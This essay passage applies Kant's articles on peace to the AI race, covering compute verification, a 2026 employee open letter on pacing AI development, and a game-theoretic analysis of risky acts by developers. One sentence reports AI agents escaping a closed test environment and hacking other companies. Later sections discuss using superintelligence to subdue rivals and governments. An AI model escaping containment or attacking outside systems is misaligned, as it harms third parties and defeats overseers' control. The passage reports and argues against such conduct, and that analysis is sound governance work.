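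*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic about verification, arguing that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is doubtful as long as companies use the same chips to serve customers and to train their strongest models.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman's later remark that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

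SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not mention funding or ask anybody to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as preparation in case a slowdown becomes necessary, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reads the letter the same way.

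A government that wanted to help could start with the needs Baker and colleagues list, including better network taps, tamper-proof enclosures, small computing clusters that both sides can trust, pilot programmes, and teams that try to defeat the proposed systems. But money for monitoring known data centres would not be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus less on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

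This work can begin before there is a treaty. In November, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. A company whose chief executive signed the letter can already keep sealed logs and leave space for monitoring devices in its next data centre.

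### Using a decisive lead to subdue rivals

Section 57 rules out wars of subjugation, in which the victor absorbs or enslaves a people, because such wars end the defeated state's existence as a moral person. Kant adds that a state may fight to keep what is its own, but not to gain so much power that it might threaten others. A government or company that used superintelligence to take control of its rivals would remove the most basic condition of any agreement, another party to agree with. It would do this by disabling their computers or taking over the governments that could regulate it, but not by winning their customers with a better product.

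The best argument for such a conquest is that it might bring about the lawful condition Kant wanted. One power could end the race, impose common rules and later give everybody a share in making them, perhaps sooner than negotiators could. Kant himself even allows states to make a defeated treaty-breaker adopt a new constitution that is less inclined to war (section 60, in Mary Gregor's translation).

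Kant considers a similar argument in section 62, where he condemns Europeans who seized other peoples' land and claimed to be spreading civilisation. The argument is that the whole earth would still be lawless if people had always had such scruples about founding states by force. Kant replies that revolutionaries make the same excuse when they propose to be unjust once and for all so that justice can rest on a firmer foundation afterwards, and he rejects it in both cases.

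In practice, moreover, nobody could hold the victor to its promise to share power. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that whoever controlled a superintelligence would also gain unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to contain. The victor's own citizens might then lose the lawful condition they already had. Offering the rivals terms while they can still refuse would be a less final use of a decisive lead.

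### Taking a 20% risk with an agreement

In most real cases, a developer's act would only risk making a later agreement impossible. In a hypothetical case, an act gains a developer 5 now but has a 20% chance of destroying a future agreement worth 20 to it. The expected loss is 0.20 × 20 = 4, which is less than the gain, so weighing expected value permits the act. A strict prohibition would forbid it even if the gain were 50.

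It is unclear whether article 6 forbids acts that only risk making trust impossible. Kant forbids acts that *would* make trust impossible, and he says that the forbidden means *inevitably* lead to extermination. Taken literally, this bans only acts that are certain to prevent peace, which would leave almost nothing forbidden. But if the article banned every act with any risk of preventing peace, a developer could hardly release a product.

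The wording of section 57 suggests an answer between these two. It requires that the principles on which a party acts *always* leave a way out, so one can ask what would happen if every party took such risks. Suppose there are five developers, the agreement is worth 20 to each, and each can perform the act once. If all five do, the agreement survives with a probability of 0.80⁵ ≈ 33%. The table shows what one developer can expect.

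| | The other four refrain | The other four act |
|---|---|---|
| It refrains | 20 | 8.2 |
| It acts | 21 | 11.6 |

The five developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If all of them act, each gets 11.6 instead of 20, even though none has miscalculated. They would all be better off under a rule against the act that everyone kept. But if each act carried only a one-in-a-million risk of destroying the agreement, the agreement would almost certainly survive even if all five acted.

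This reading forbids the 20% risk and allows the tiny one, but it sets no threshold between them. It also reintroduces forecasts, which Ripstein's account of treachery does not need. Publishing a model's weights deceives nobody, so section 57 can count against it only because of its effects.

Somebody who weighs expected value still has reasons for caution. The act's expected value becomes negative once the risk exceeds 25%, and a developer that wants the gain is badly placed to tell 20% from 30%. A safer alternative may also be better, since an act that gains 3 without endangering the agreement has a higher expected value than one that gains 5 but loses 4 on average.

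### When restraint lets a reckless rival win

Restraint can also close off an agreement if it lets a reckless rival win the race. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this if a developer holds back, and that the rival's victory would end any prospect of an agreement. A risky act would reduce that chance to 5%, but has its own 20% chance of destroying the agreement. The total risk if the developer acts is

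1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%,

so the act makes an agreement more likely to survive.

Kant would probably still forbid the action, because his rule limits what a party itself may do and does not require that party to prevent the same result by any means. His reply to the revolutionaries supports this reading. But this is hard to accept when the rule is meant to keep a later agreement possible and following it makes that less likely.

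But the objection does not apply equally to the four kinds of act. Publishing a dangerous model's weights gives them to the reckless rival too. Destroying records and hiding chips from future inspectors do little to speed up a developer. A developer able to subdue its rivals has already won the race and can use its lead to negotiate.

Of these actions, only letting AI systems run the research would clearly help a developer stay ahead, and the developer can reverse that decision as long as it keeps records and its staff can stop the systems. If it could stay ahead only by giving up those safeguards, it would be taking much the same risk as the rival it feared, and outsiders would have little reason to prefer that it win.
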